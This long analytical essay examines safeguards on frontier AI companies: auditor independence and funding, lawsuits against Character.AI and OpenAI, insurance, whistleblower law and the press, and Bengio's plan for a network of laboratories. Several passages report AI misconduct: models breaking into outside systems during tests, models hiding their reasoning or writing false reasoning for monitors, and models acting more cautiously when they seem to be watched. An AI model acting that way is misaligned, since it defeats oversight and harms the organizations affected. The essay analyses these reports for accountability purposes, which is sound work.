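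None of this proves that anyone softened a finding. An auditor who has trained large models knows where to look for problems, and former colleagues may speak more freely to someone they trust. But auditors may also share the company's idea of what is normal, or hesitate to damage a place where they might want to work. Putting evaluators in the company's offices, as Anthropic has proposed, could increase these risks. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors who join staff for Friday drinks come to see them almost as friends. But Chiodo insists that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are as useless to them as none.

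### A few donors, with shares in the same companies

Evaluators that refuse companies' money get much of their funding from Coefficient Giving, which mostly distributes the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists at least $34.6 million from Coefficient since March 2025, including $22.7 million in October 2026. MATS, a program that trains many of the field's new researchers, received about $15.5 million from Coefficient in 2025, according to MATS's *Financial Transparency*. The fact-checking page *All Source Checks* confirms that Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, recorded $28 million in grants for technical AI safety in 2024, and that 68% of this went to evaluations and benchmarks. If Coefficient changed its priorities, it could therefore weaken several evaluators and reduce the supply of new researchers to succeed them.

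METR is less exposed. It secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Gyges suspects that $10 million from a Coefficient-funded program at RAND was always meant for METR, but admits that this is unproven. Even if it is true, the $10 million would be a modest part of METR's income.

Donors' wealth is a more awkward problem. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and another major safety donor, both invested in Anthropic, and Tallinn led its first large funding round in 2021. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and its shares now trade publicly, so a growing part of the money for AI safety may soon come from Anthropic stock. Even if no donor interferes, an evaluator can see that a damning report might shrink next year's grants.

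The field has already lost a large donor. By September 2022, a charitable fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had committed about $160 million, much of it to work on AI and other catastrophic risks. FTX collapsed that November. The fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund would probably not honor many of its grants. Some grantees had hired people or turned down other money because they expected the grants. Others had received money that FTX's creditors might reclaim. The Alignment Research Center, then METR's parent, decided to return $1.25 million, and the charity group Effective Ventures later agreed to repay about $27 million.

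Open Philanthropy was the obvious backup, but it paused most new commitments in the same area while it worked out how to respond. Its resources had already shrunk because Facebook's parent company lost nearly two-thirds of its market value that year. The two funders had different owners and businesses, but a bad year for technology and cryptocurrency hurt both.

FTX had also put $500 million into Anthropic, so the same fortune supported both an AI company and people worried about AI companies. A crash in AI shares could now do wider damage, because companies would have reason to cut their safety teams just as donors had less to give to the outsiders who check on those companies.

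### Borrowed models and shared tools

AI companies also give METR access and free tokens, the units they charge by for use of their models. METR uses these for evaluations, research and engineering. Gyges thinks they are worth millions of dollars and so count as a form of payment. Smaller evaluators would struggle to buy as much at list prices.

During the November assessment, METR spent most of the tokens Anthropic provided on analyzing data, so Anthropic's models presumably helped to analyze the evidence about Anthropic. This is efficient, but models tend to miss one another's mistakes, and a model that was hiding something could not be trusted to help audit itself. METR's *Updates* include a warning from October that AI systems could cover up evidence of their misbehavior.

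Testing from inside a company can also change what the auditor sees. Krywko reports that Transluce, a nonprofit lab, gave models the same tasks while varying who the user seemed to be. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI lab. The effect was small on average, but newer models' visible reasoning no longer shows that they have recognized the user.

Four incidents at Anthropic show both the value and the danger of outside help. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. Anthropic had found three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, its staff discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. They then widened the search to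 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. METR didn't find the missing set, but Anthropic might not have looked again if it hadn't had to satisfy an outsider. Gujarat's repeat measurements provided the same kind of check, which doesn't require people to agree on a theory of AI risk.

But all four incidents happened in tests built by one outside partner. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake connected them to it. If several developers buy their tests from the same supplier, one such mistake could affect them all. Auditors can also leak secrets. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

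### What stricter independence would cost

People who want strict rules can point to finance, where American law makes a member of an audit team wait a year before taking a senior financial job at the client. A longer wait for AI auditors, a ban on owning shares in AI companies and a limit on funding from any one donor would remove most of the conflicts above. The public would also find reassuring reports easier to believe, because people now have reason to suspect that the company's friends wrote them, even when the reports are honest.

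Opponents can answer that hardly anyone would be left to do the audits. METR has about 35 employees, and not all of them evaluate models. A permanent team of ten at each of the accord's six signatories would take 60 people. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, which would take far more. Suppose 200 people in the world could do this work well, and 60% of them have recently worked for AI companies or own shares in them. A rule that excluded that 60%, and then half of the rest because they relied on the same donor, would leave 40 people.

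Less expert auditors would also miss more. Suppose an insider finds 90% of serious problems but leaves one in five of those out of the report, while an outsider finds only 60% but reports them all. The insider exposes 72%, so replacing the insider with the outsider would expose fewer problems. The outsider exposes more only if the insider suppresses more than a third of what they find. If both audit the company, and whether one reports a problem is independent of whether the other does, together they expose about 89%.

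That calculation favors pairing an insider with an outsider over banning either, but it overstates the insider's reliability. People are most tempted to soften the findings that would harm the company most, and an audit exists to report those findings. Two separate reports would help only if the insider knew that the outsider would see the same evidence and could publish a disagreement.

Changing how auditors are paid and selected is better than banning certain staff and donors, because it disqualifies nobody. A levy of $10 million a year on each of the six signatories would raise $60 million a year, which is less than METR recently raised in six months and a small fraction of what these companies spend on computing. A public body could use the money to assign auditors, pay them and have a second team repeat part of their work. METR could still take part despite its staff's friendships, but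 Anthropic could no longer decide whether METR returned for another audit.

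## Courts and insurers

Private parties, such as the family of a customer who died, can sue an AI company even if it has shut out its auditors and the regulator has lost the staff or interest to act. They start most American lawsuits, often with lawyers who are paid only if they win. Judges don't depend on an agency's budget, and federal judges keep their posts for life. Courts can also order discovery, which requires each side to hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath.

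Tobacco litigation shows that courts can be an effective safeguard but can take decades to work. Cigarette makers won almost every case for four decades. In the 1990s, state governments sued to recover the cost of treating smokers, and Minnesota's case alone forced the companies to release about 35 million pages of documents. In 1998 the largest manufacturers agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. Congress did not give the Food and Drug Administration power over cigarettes until 2009, so the courts acted against the companies when the regulator could not, but millions of smokers had already died.

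If courts make AI companies pay for harm, the companies will want insurance, and insurers could push them to take precautions before harm occurs. An insurer has to estimate how likely claims are, and it can charge careless customers more or refuse to cover them. In the nineteenth century, the Hartford Steam Boiler company inspected the boilers it insured. After a wave of ransomware attacks around 2020, insurers began to demand safer login methods from companies that wanted cyber insurance.

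### Character.AI, from the first lawsuit to the auction

Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) reports her allegations that a chatbot drew him into a sexual relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims go forward and was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

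Other families sued too. Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) reports that the company agreed in early 2026 to settle five cases, including Garcia's. The settlements spared the families a trial, but they meant that no jury reached a verdict and no appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning.

After the lawsuits, Character.AI added pop-ups that direct users to mental health resources. In late 2025 it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the company called these "extraordinary steps". The suits were not the only pressure on the company, because senators and the Federal Trade Commission were also asking questions by then. But Garcia sued eleven months before the commission ordered chatbot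 companies to explain how they protected children. The restriction still came about twenty months after Sewell's death.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Its debts exceeded $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. An investment bank had earlier approached about 28 possible buyers and investors and received one proposal, which did not lead to a deal. *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the feedback that the "litigation and regulatory overhang" was too great. Investors were evidently aware of the liability risk, as the theory predicts.

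Liability was probably not the main cause of the collapse, though. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) gives figures from the chief executive's court declaration, as 404 Media reported them. The company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026, about $7 million a month, while its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month. Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that, according to the filings, the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems.

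### What the insolvency left unpaid

The December 1 auction produced two winning bids. Disney will pay $20 million for a license to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. A new company called Smirks and Pangs will take over the platform. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) puts the company's bid at more than $32 million "in cash and other valuable consideration". The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. The court will consider both sales on December 7 and 8.

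Disney had already paid $7.5 million before the bankruptcy, so the sales would bring in about $37 million in new cash. That is less than the debts, and the company was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month in August. Secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy are paid first, and people with injury claims normally share what is left with the other unsecured creditors. Kentucky and Pennsylvania, which have sued the company, are among the twenty largest unsecured creditors. The early filings didn't explain how the remaining lawsuits would be treated.

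Bankruptcy also freezes most lawsuits against a company, and Character.AI wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A buyer could then run the same chatbots without owing anything for harm they had already done. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors* that the company told the court its roughly 163 million past and present users were not creditors, and that it planned to inform them mainly through its blog and app. A family that had not yet sued could easily miss the deadline for making a claim.

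The company had once been worth far more. In August 2024, two months before Garcia sued, Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion to license its technology and rehired its founders, and much of the money went to investors and employees. Google was a defendant in the Garcia case and joined the settlement. When a company is insolvent, plaintiffs can sue a richer partner, but this works only if a court finds the partner responsible.

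The safety changes may not last under a new owner either. Forty-two attorneys general objected that the proposed contract didn't require the buyer to follow Character.AI's privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026). They also said that the buyer had to hire only one employee, the company's top lawyer. The announced deal leaves out the accounts of users under 18, as the states had demanded, and Smirks and Pangs has promised to maintain safety standards. That promise, made to win an auction, is weaker than a court order. But California, Colorado, New York and Connecticut have chatbot safety laws that take effect in January, and these may preserve some of what the lawsuits achieved.

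### The cases against OpenAI

OpenAI is a better test of liability because it has much more money to lose. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued it in California over his suicide. They alleged that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm without ending the conversations. OpenAI denied responsibility that November, arguing that Adam had broken its terms of use by getting around the safeguards and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

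Seven more suits followed in November 2025, four of them over suicides. In December the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman killed by her son, sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had fed the son's delusions. All these cases depend on whether a court treats a chatbot as a product with a defective design, and whether the company can shift the blame to the user. If OpenAI won on either point in a higher court, most of the other suits would weaken at once.

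The plaintiffs share lawyers too. The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project worked on Garcia's case and on the seven November suits, and the Tech Justice Law Project also represents the Raines. Thousands of people could in principle sue an AI company, but the early cases have relied on a few lawyers with the expertise and money to bring them.

OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raines sued. As with Character.AI, publicity and political pressure were also growing, so the timing only suggests that the lawsuit helped.

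### Insurers look for a way out

Insurers rely on independent failures as much as safety engineers do. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, and each has a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year because its AI makes a mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the insurer will usually pay between $80 million and $120 million a year. But if all the businesses use the same model and one flaw would hit them all, the insurer will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average cost is the same in both cases, but a $10 billion loss in one year could bankrupt the insurer.

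In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from some policies. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions. Berkley's wording would exclude nearly all claims involving AI from policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could bear a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not one AI mistake that caused thousands of losses at once.

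Verisk, which writes standard policy language for much of the American insurance industry, released optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The broadest one for general liability policies removes cover for injuries and property damage as well as for harms such as defamation. Shared wording saves insurers legal work, but it also gives them a common starting point, like the shared specification in the Knight-Leveson experiment. If many insurers adopt the same exclusion, their customers will all lose cover for the same harms.

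AI companies have had trouble getting enough insurance. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though another source told the paper the figure was much lower. Anthropic's settlement with authors over pirated books cost $1.5 billion, five times the $300 million reported for OpenAI.

In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began to offer a policy, developed by the startup Armilla, that pays if an AI tool performs well below its initial level, for example if its accuracy drops from 95% to 85%. Insurers can price this policy because they can measure the tool's performance first. It would not help much with a model that had been dangerous from the start.

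The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, another startup, works more like the boiler inspectors. It launched in 2025 with a safety standard for AI agents called AIUC-1, audits against that standard, and insurance for companies that pass. This gives businesses a financial reason to meet a standard that no law requires. Its founders include an early Anthropic employee and METR's former chief operating officer, so the insurers come from the same small pool of people as the auditors. The policies are mainly for businesses that use AI agents, and these businesses are much easier to insure than a developer whose next model might cause a catastrophe.

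### How the nuclear industry pays for accidents

Insurers faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when they could offer only $60 million of cover for each nuclear reactor. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which capped the industry's liability for an accident and at first added $500 million of government money. Today each American nuclear power plant site must have $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all large reactors must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. With 95 reactors, the two layers come to about $16 billion. The companies are not liable for damage beyond that, and Congress must decide what else to do.

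The arrangement avoids the problem that Character.AI's creditors have, since the money doesn't depend on the solvency of the company that caused the accident. It also gives every owner a reason to care about the others' safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the nuclear industry set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose ratings the industry's mutual insurer takes into account.

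Critics see the cap as a subsidy because an owner has less reason to prevent losses it would never have to pay for. Those losses could be very large. Japan required Fukushima's operator to have ¥120 billion of cover for the site, and the company has paid more than ¥10 trillion in compensation, over 80 times as much, with the government's support.

A pool for AI would also have far fewer members. If the six companies that signed the White House accord had to raise the same amount as the operators of the 95 reactors, each would owe about $2.6 billion. The richest could afford that in a normal year. But a serious AI accident would probably cause their shares to fall together, just when they had to pay.

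### Do courts and insurers fail separately?

Liability and insurance are largely not independent safeguards, even if a plan lists them separately, because insurers respond to liability. If courts don't make companies pay, insurers have no claims to worry about and no reason to demand precautions. Insurance can make a good court system work earlier and more reliably, but it can't substitute for one.

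Courts are more independent of regulators than insurers are of courts, although Congress could weaken both with one bill that overrides state injury law and preempts state safety laws. Courts usually act only after someone has been harmed. A judge can forbid a dangerous act in advance, but a plaintiff would first have to show that serious harm was likely, which is hard when experts disagree about the risk.

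The largest losses would exceed what courts could collect or insurers could cover. If AI helped someone start a pandemic that killed a million Americans, and a court valued each life at $10 million, the damages would be $10 trillion. All American property and casualty insurers together have roughly $1 trillion in capital, which must also cover fires, storms and car accidents. No AI company could pay such a judgment either. Once the likely damages exceed what a company is worth, the threat of a larger judgment gives it no further reason to be careful.

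### Mandatory cover and damages for near misses

One response is to require AI developers to carry insurance, as most American states do for drivers. Suppose a company worth $100 million could spend $3 million a year to cut the annual chance of a $1 billion accident from 2% to 1%. The precaution would prevent $10 million of expected harm a year, but the company can't lose more than it has, so it would save only $1 million, less than the precaution costs. If the company had to buy $500 million of cover, the precaution would reduce the insurer's expected payments by $5 million a year, and the insurer could offer a discount large enough to pay for it. Mandatory cover would also leave money for victims after a bankruptcy like Character.AI's.

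The recent exclusions suggest that many insurers would refuse to sell such policies. Supporters could argue that a developer nobody will insure may be too dangerous to operate, but insurers may also refuse to cover a small risk because they can't estimate it. A government would then have to choose between banning the developer and lowering the requirement. Insurers that do take part may compete by asking fewer questions. A government reinsurance fund could keep the market open, though taxpayers would bear part of the risk.

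In a 2024 paper on tort law and catastrophic AI risk, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way to deal with losses too large for any insurer. When an AI system causes a modest harm that could have been a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages based on the larger risk. Suppose an AI agent escapes its developer's control and does $100 million of damage, and a court finds there was a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss from that disaster is $1 billion, so the developer would pay $1 billion in punitive damages on top of the $100 million. This would give developers a reason to prevent disasters they could never pay for.

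This is the best answer to the objection that liability comes too late, because it lets a court act on a warning. But it would require changes in the law. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. The example reaches that ratio, and many near misses do so little damage that the ratio would be much higher. A jury would also have to quantify a risk that METR and Anthropic struggle to estimate with far more information. And California, where most leading developers are based, doesn't allow insurers to pay punitive damages, so the threat of them would affect the companies but give their insurers no reason to demand precautions.

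## Whistleblowers and the press

A court usually acts after someone has suffered harm, but a company's employees may notice a danger while they are still building the model. A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone who might stop it, such as a manager, a regulator or a journalist. Companies can discourage this reporting. The best-documented case in AI is the agreement that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign until May 2024.

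### OpenAI's exit agreements

Employees of AI startups often get most of their pay in shares, which they expect to keep once vested, usually after a set period of work. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024), published on the news site Vox on May 17, 2024, revealed that OpenAI's exit agreement barred departing employees from criticizing the company for life. Admitting that the agreement existed would also break it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then spoke out, could lose vested shares probably worth millions of dollars.

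Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign, though most of the others did. By refusing, he put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

OpenAI told Piper that it had never canceled anyone's vested shares and never would. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized for the clause and said he hadn't known about it. His claim became hard to believe on May 22, when Vox published documents showing that in April 2023 he had signed papers that let OpenAI take back vested shares or stop people from selling them. OpenAI's shares didn't trade publicly, so former employees could usually sell only when the company organized a sale. One who refused to sign and sought legal advice was told in writing that he would be shut out of those sales, which would have made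 his shares almost useless to him even if OpenAI never canceled them.

That week OpenAI removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported. The ban stayed in place for those whose agreements also barred OpenAI from criticizing them.

In June, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to stop banning criticism, to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that they gave few details of what worried them.

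The Washington Post reported in July that whistleblowers had also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which prohibits companies from obstructing reports to it. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up any reward for doing so. OpenAI said its policies protected the right to make such reports. The SEC has fined other firms over similar wording, including $18 million for a JPMorgan subsidiary in January 2024, but it apparently hasn't announced a penalty for OpenAI.

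| Channel | What it contributed | Likely result without it |
|---|---|---|
| Former employees | Refused to sign, and supplied the documents | Reporters would have had only rumors |
| Vox | Publicity, and a comparison of the documents with executives' statements | A quieter and narrower correction |
| Right-to-warn letter | Demands on the whole industry | The affair might have ended as a dispute about one company's contracts |
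| SEC complaint | A claim that the agreements were illegal | Less reason for Congress to take an interest |

The last column is guesswork, because OpenAI might have removed the clause anyway. Its strategy chief told staff that the company had noticed the clause about a month earlier. But the clause dated from 2019, and that same spring an OpenAI representative had told a departing employee that the company was "just doing things by the book". OpenAI released former employees as a group only when Vox had the documents. Without the few people who refused to sign or leaked documents, the other channels would have had little information to act on.

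One later effect of the release came in April 2025, when twelve former employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Fortune (2025) reported. One of them, Todor Markov, declared that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew of the exit agreements. By then Markov worked at Anthropic and Musk owned xAI, so the court was hearing criticism of OpenAI from people connected to its rivals.

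### What the law now protects

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the dangers that worry AI researchers do not involve breaking the law. Two recent laws and a bill in Congress are meant to address this gap.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act | US AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | In force since January 2026 | Reporting tool since November 2025; legal protection since August 2026 | Introduced in May 2025; still pending in August 2026 |
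| **Who is covered** | Employees, but not contractors | People who work with AI providers, including contractors and shareholders | Current and former employees and contractors |
| **What they may report** | Violations of the law; some safety staff may also report catastrophic risks | Violations of the AI Act | Violations of federal law, serious dangers that a company fails to address, and security gaps |
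| **To whom** | Government or managers | The EU's AI Office | Regulators, Congress or managers |
| **Going to the press** | Not explicitly protected | Protected in limited cases, such as imminent danger | Not listed |

The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds the California law's coverage uncertain. The law covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of serious incidents when they report a catastrophic risk that doesn't involve breaking a law. This group could be as small as a few people on the safety team, or it could include anyone who works on information security. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The largest developers must offer an anonymous internal channel and tell their boards about its reports every quarter,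 but nothing explicitly stops them from trying to identify who made a report. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, so the employee's right to sue for damages is the greater deterrent.

The European tool accepts anonymous reports and lets the AI Office ask follow-up questions without learning who sent them, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The office should normally report back within three months, eucrim notes.

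The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* responds most directly to agreements like OpenAI's, because no contract could waive the rights it creates. A worker who won a case would get their job back and twice their lost pay. In June 2026 its sponsors proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an employee who foresaw that OpenAI's models might break into Hugging Face and told a government body. It's unclear whether current law would protect that employee from retaliation; the bill would settle the question. But neither the bill nor SB 53 clearly protects anyone who gives documents to a reporter, which is how OpenAI's agreements became public.

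Nobody appears to have publicly relied on SB 53's new protections in 2026. The closest case is Devin Kim's, described in Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Kim sued xAI under California law in June, alleging that a manager fired him just before he was due to present to company leaders on AI safety. The firing was in September 2025, before SB 53 took effect. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a safety executive who had raised child-safety concerns about a planned product. The company said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Her concerns probably fell outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

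Confidential reports may have been useful even if no one outside heard of them. From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymized yearly summaries of the reports the office receives.

### What Axios learned about unreleased models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on November 24, reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen unnamed sources described models that had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it to satisfy human monitors. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

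Outsiders could confirm some of the background. Both companies had used unreleased models to prove mathematical results, and unreleased OpenAI models had hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic had disclosed in August that its staff heavily used an unreleased "Model 2", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). But Anthropic said it routinely trained exploratory models that it never meant to release, so holding a model back doesn't prove it is dangerous.

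The central claims were much harder to check. Readers couldn't see the tests, tell which company's models had hidden their reasoning, or learn how many of the sources were employees. Two dozen people could be most of the people who had worked with a particular model or a tiny share of the staff. METR's assessment of Anthropic that month couldn't establish whether the claims were true either, because METR lacked unrestricted access to unreleased models.

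Other public warnings provide some support. Fortune (2026) reported that a researcher named Marks had resigned from Anthropic in September and said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". But Axios did not name its sources, and Marks may have been one of them, in which case the two reports are partly the same evidence.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. Six days later, Amodei announced what was apparently the same delay. The article therefore can't have caused the delay, though it did make it public sooner.

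### Insiders and reporters in series

Suppose an insider has a 50% chance of speaking up about a danger, and a newspaper that hears from the insider has a 50% chance of confirming and publishing the story. If the newspaper can't learn of the danger any other way, the public finds out only 25% of the time. If whistleblowers and the press were independent safeguards, and each had a 50% chance of alerting the public without the other, at least one would work 75% of the time.

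A ban on criticizing the company makes employees less likely to take a concern to a reporter, and less likely to act as the second source that reporters usually look for. It can also keep evidence from regulators and auditors. A plan that lists whistleblower protection, a free press and a well-informed regulator as three safeguards may therefore depend on the same few employees for all of them.

Reporters can sometimes find problems without insiders. They learned how Character.AI had spent its money from court filings, and any reader of Anthropic's share documents could see that the company had crossed its own threshold. Whistleblowers can also go straight to a regulator, or warn the public themselves, as Kokotajlo did in an online post when he resigned. These routes work best for dangers that leave a public record or that one person can describe convincingly without documents, and the behavior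 of a secret model fits neither description.

Owning shares gives insiders another reason to stay quiet, even without a restrictive contract. An employee with $2 million in stock loses $200,000 if a damaging story cuts the price by 10%. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, its staff should eventually be able to sell without the company's permission, which removes the particular threat OpenAI used. They would still lose money if they gave a warning that alarmed investors. Employees who own shares will therefore probably give fewer warnings, but the warnings they give will be more credible.

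### Who pays the newsrooms

On May 29, 2024, a week after the second Vox article, Vox's parent company announced a deal that let OpenAI use its journalism. Piper complained publicly that the company hadn't consulted its writers, but also said that Vox's editor in chief had promised in writing never to interfere in such coverage. Piper threatened to quit if the promise proved false. Vox now discloses the deal in articles about OpenAI and says its reporting remains editorially independent.

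Many other publishers have similar ties. News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, signed a deal with OpenAI that the Journal reported could be worth more than $250 million over five years. Axios agreed to a three-year partnership in January 2025, under which OpenAI paid for local newsletters in four more cities. Since then, the Journal has reported the firing of the safety executive and Axios has reported the employees' fears about unreleased models. OpenAI can't have welcomed either story, so they are decent evidence that the separation between newsroom and business side works, though outsiders can't count the stories editors chose not to pursue.

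The New York Times has the opposite conflict of interest, since it is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. A press in which some publishers take OpenAI's money and others sue it is safer than one in which they all have the same interest, though readers might discount the Times's criticism because of the lawsuit.

Donors are a less visible link between reporters and the organizations they cover. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays for early-career reporters to work in established newsrooms, and its funders have included Open Philanthropy, which also supports many of the evaluators those reporters might cover. Vox's Future Perfect section, where Piper's article appeared, has disclosed funding from a foundation whose main donor was an early investor in Anthropic. Tarbell and Vox say that donors have no control over coverage. Even if that is true, a donor's collapse can cut funding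 for reporters and safety groups at the same time. When FTX failed in 2022, Future Perfect had to suspend a reporting project that Sam Bankman-Fried's family foundation had agreed to fund.

### Mistakes and secrets

Leaks can mislead the public. In November 2023, days after OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman, Reuters reported that researchers had sent the board a letter warning of a discovery that could threaten humanity. Reuters hadn't seen the letter, and The Verge soon quoted a source who said the board had never received it. Readers couldn't tell which anonymous account was right. If several alarming stories turn out to be wrong, people may ignore a correct one.

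A leak can also help rivals or thieves, since evidence that a model is dangerous may reveal how the company built it. Companies respond by telling fewer people about each project. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had restricted access to its most sensitive work after fears that Chinese competitors were copying it. Such limits protect secrets, but they leave fewer potential whistleblowers and make it easier to work out who talked. They would also weaken whistleblowing as a layer of treaty verification.

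The right-to-warn letter accepts part of this argument. It says that employees should protect trade secrets and that, once there is an adequate anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent body, they should use it before going public. SB 53 now requires the largest developers to provide the internal part of that channel. Trying the internal channel first is reasonable for most concerns, as long as employees can still go public if the board does nothing. OpenAI's management knew about its exit clause for about a month without telling former employees, but released them from it within a week of the first article.

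## Two plans that divide control among many parties

Whistleblowers, auditors and courts try to restrain the few companies that have the most capable AI. Two transition plans would instead spread such AI among many owners in several countries, so that no single owner could cause a disaster unopposed. Yoshua Bengio's *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023) proposed a network of nonprofit laboratories. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) recommended Plan A, an agreement between the United States and China.

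### Bengio's network of laboratories

Bengio expects regulation to fail somewhere, because some countries will have weak rules, companies and armies will cut corners, and criminals will ignore the law. Any of them could produce a rogue AI, a powerful AI that pursues harmful goals, whether or not a person intended it to. People would then need defensive AI at least as capable as the rogue one, and Bengio wants laboratories in several democracies to develop it.

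*Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, by Bengio, describes a plan that "hinges on avoiding a single point of failure" and therefore involves several countries. If one democracy collapsed, or its laboratory accidentally created a rogue AI, the others would have AI of similar strength to resist it. Bengio leaves out authoritarian states because they lack checks and balances. He compares a dictator to a machine-learning system that considers only one explanation of its data, and a democracy to one that weighs every plausible explanation. The comparison is too favorable to democracies, since a war scare can push most parties and voters toward the same mistake.

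Bengio concedes that for-profit laboratories could raise money faster and from several competing sources. But investors would want them to win customers and hide discoveries from rivals. They would also want AI that acts on its own, which has more commercial uses but is less safe. A company that kept a major discovery secret could get so far ahead that nobody could contain its mistakes.

Government laboratories pose a different problem, because a government might use the AI for military or economic dominance, or against its opponents at home. Bengio therefore wants independent nonprofit laboratories funded mostly by public money. Several democracies would negotiate the terms together and rule out such uses. An umbrella organization would coordinate the laboratories, set their safety standards and perhaps pool some of their funding and computing. It would also work with a global body that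 includes nondemocratic countries.

The umbrella organization could become a single point of failure. If its safety standard overlooked a danger, every laboratory might overlook it. The laboratories would also share their results to stay equally capable, so they could all adopt the same flawed method. An AI meant to contain a rogue might then go wrong for the same reason the rogue did. Bengio wants the laboratories to pursue different approaches, but the proposal doesn't require them to.

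More laboratories also mean more chances for an accident. Suppose each has a 2% chance per year of creating a rogue AI. With five laboratories, the chance that at least one does so is about 9.6%. Suppose also that nobody could contain a rogue AI from a lone laboratory. The network would then be safer than a single laboratory only if the other four could contain a rogue AI more than about 79% of the time. This comparison leaves out rogue AIs built elsewhere, which are Bengio's main reason for wanting the network.

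Bengio would keep much of the research secret so that criminals or a rogue AI couldn't study the defenses. He expects most rogue AIs to come from published methods, so secret laboratories could stay ahead of them. But secrecy would also keep out independent researchers and reporters, so the main checks on the laboratories would be one another and the governments that fund them.

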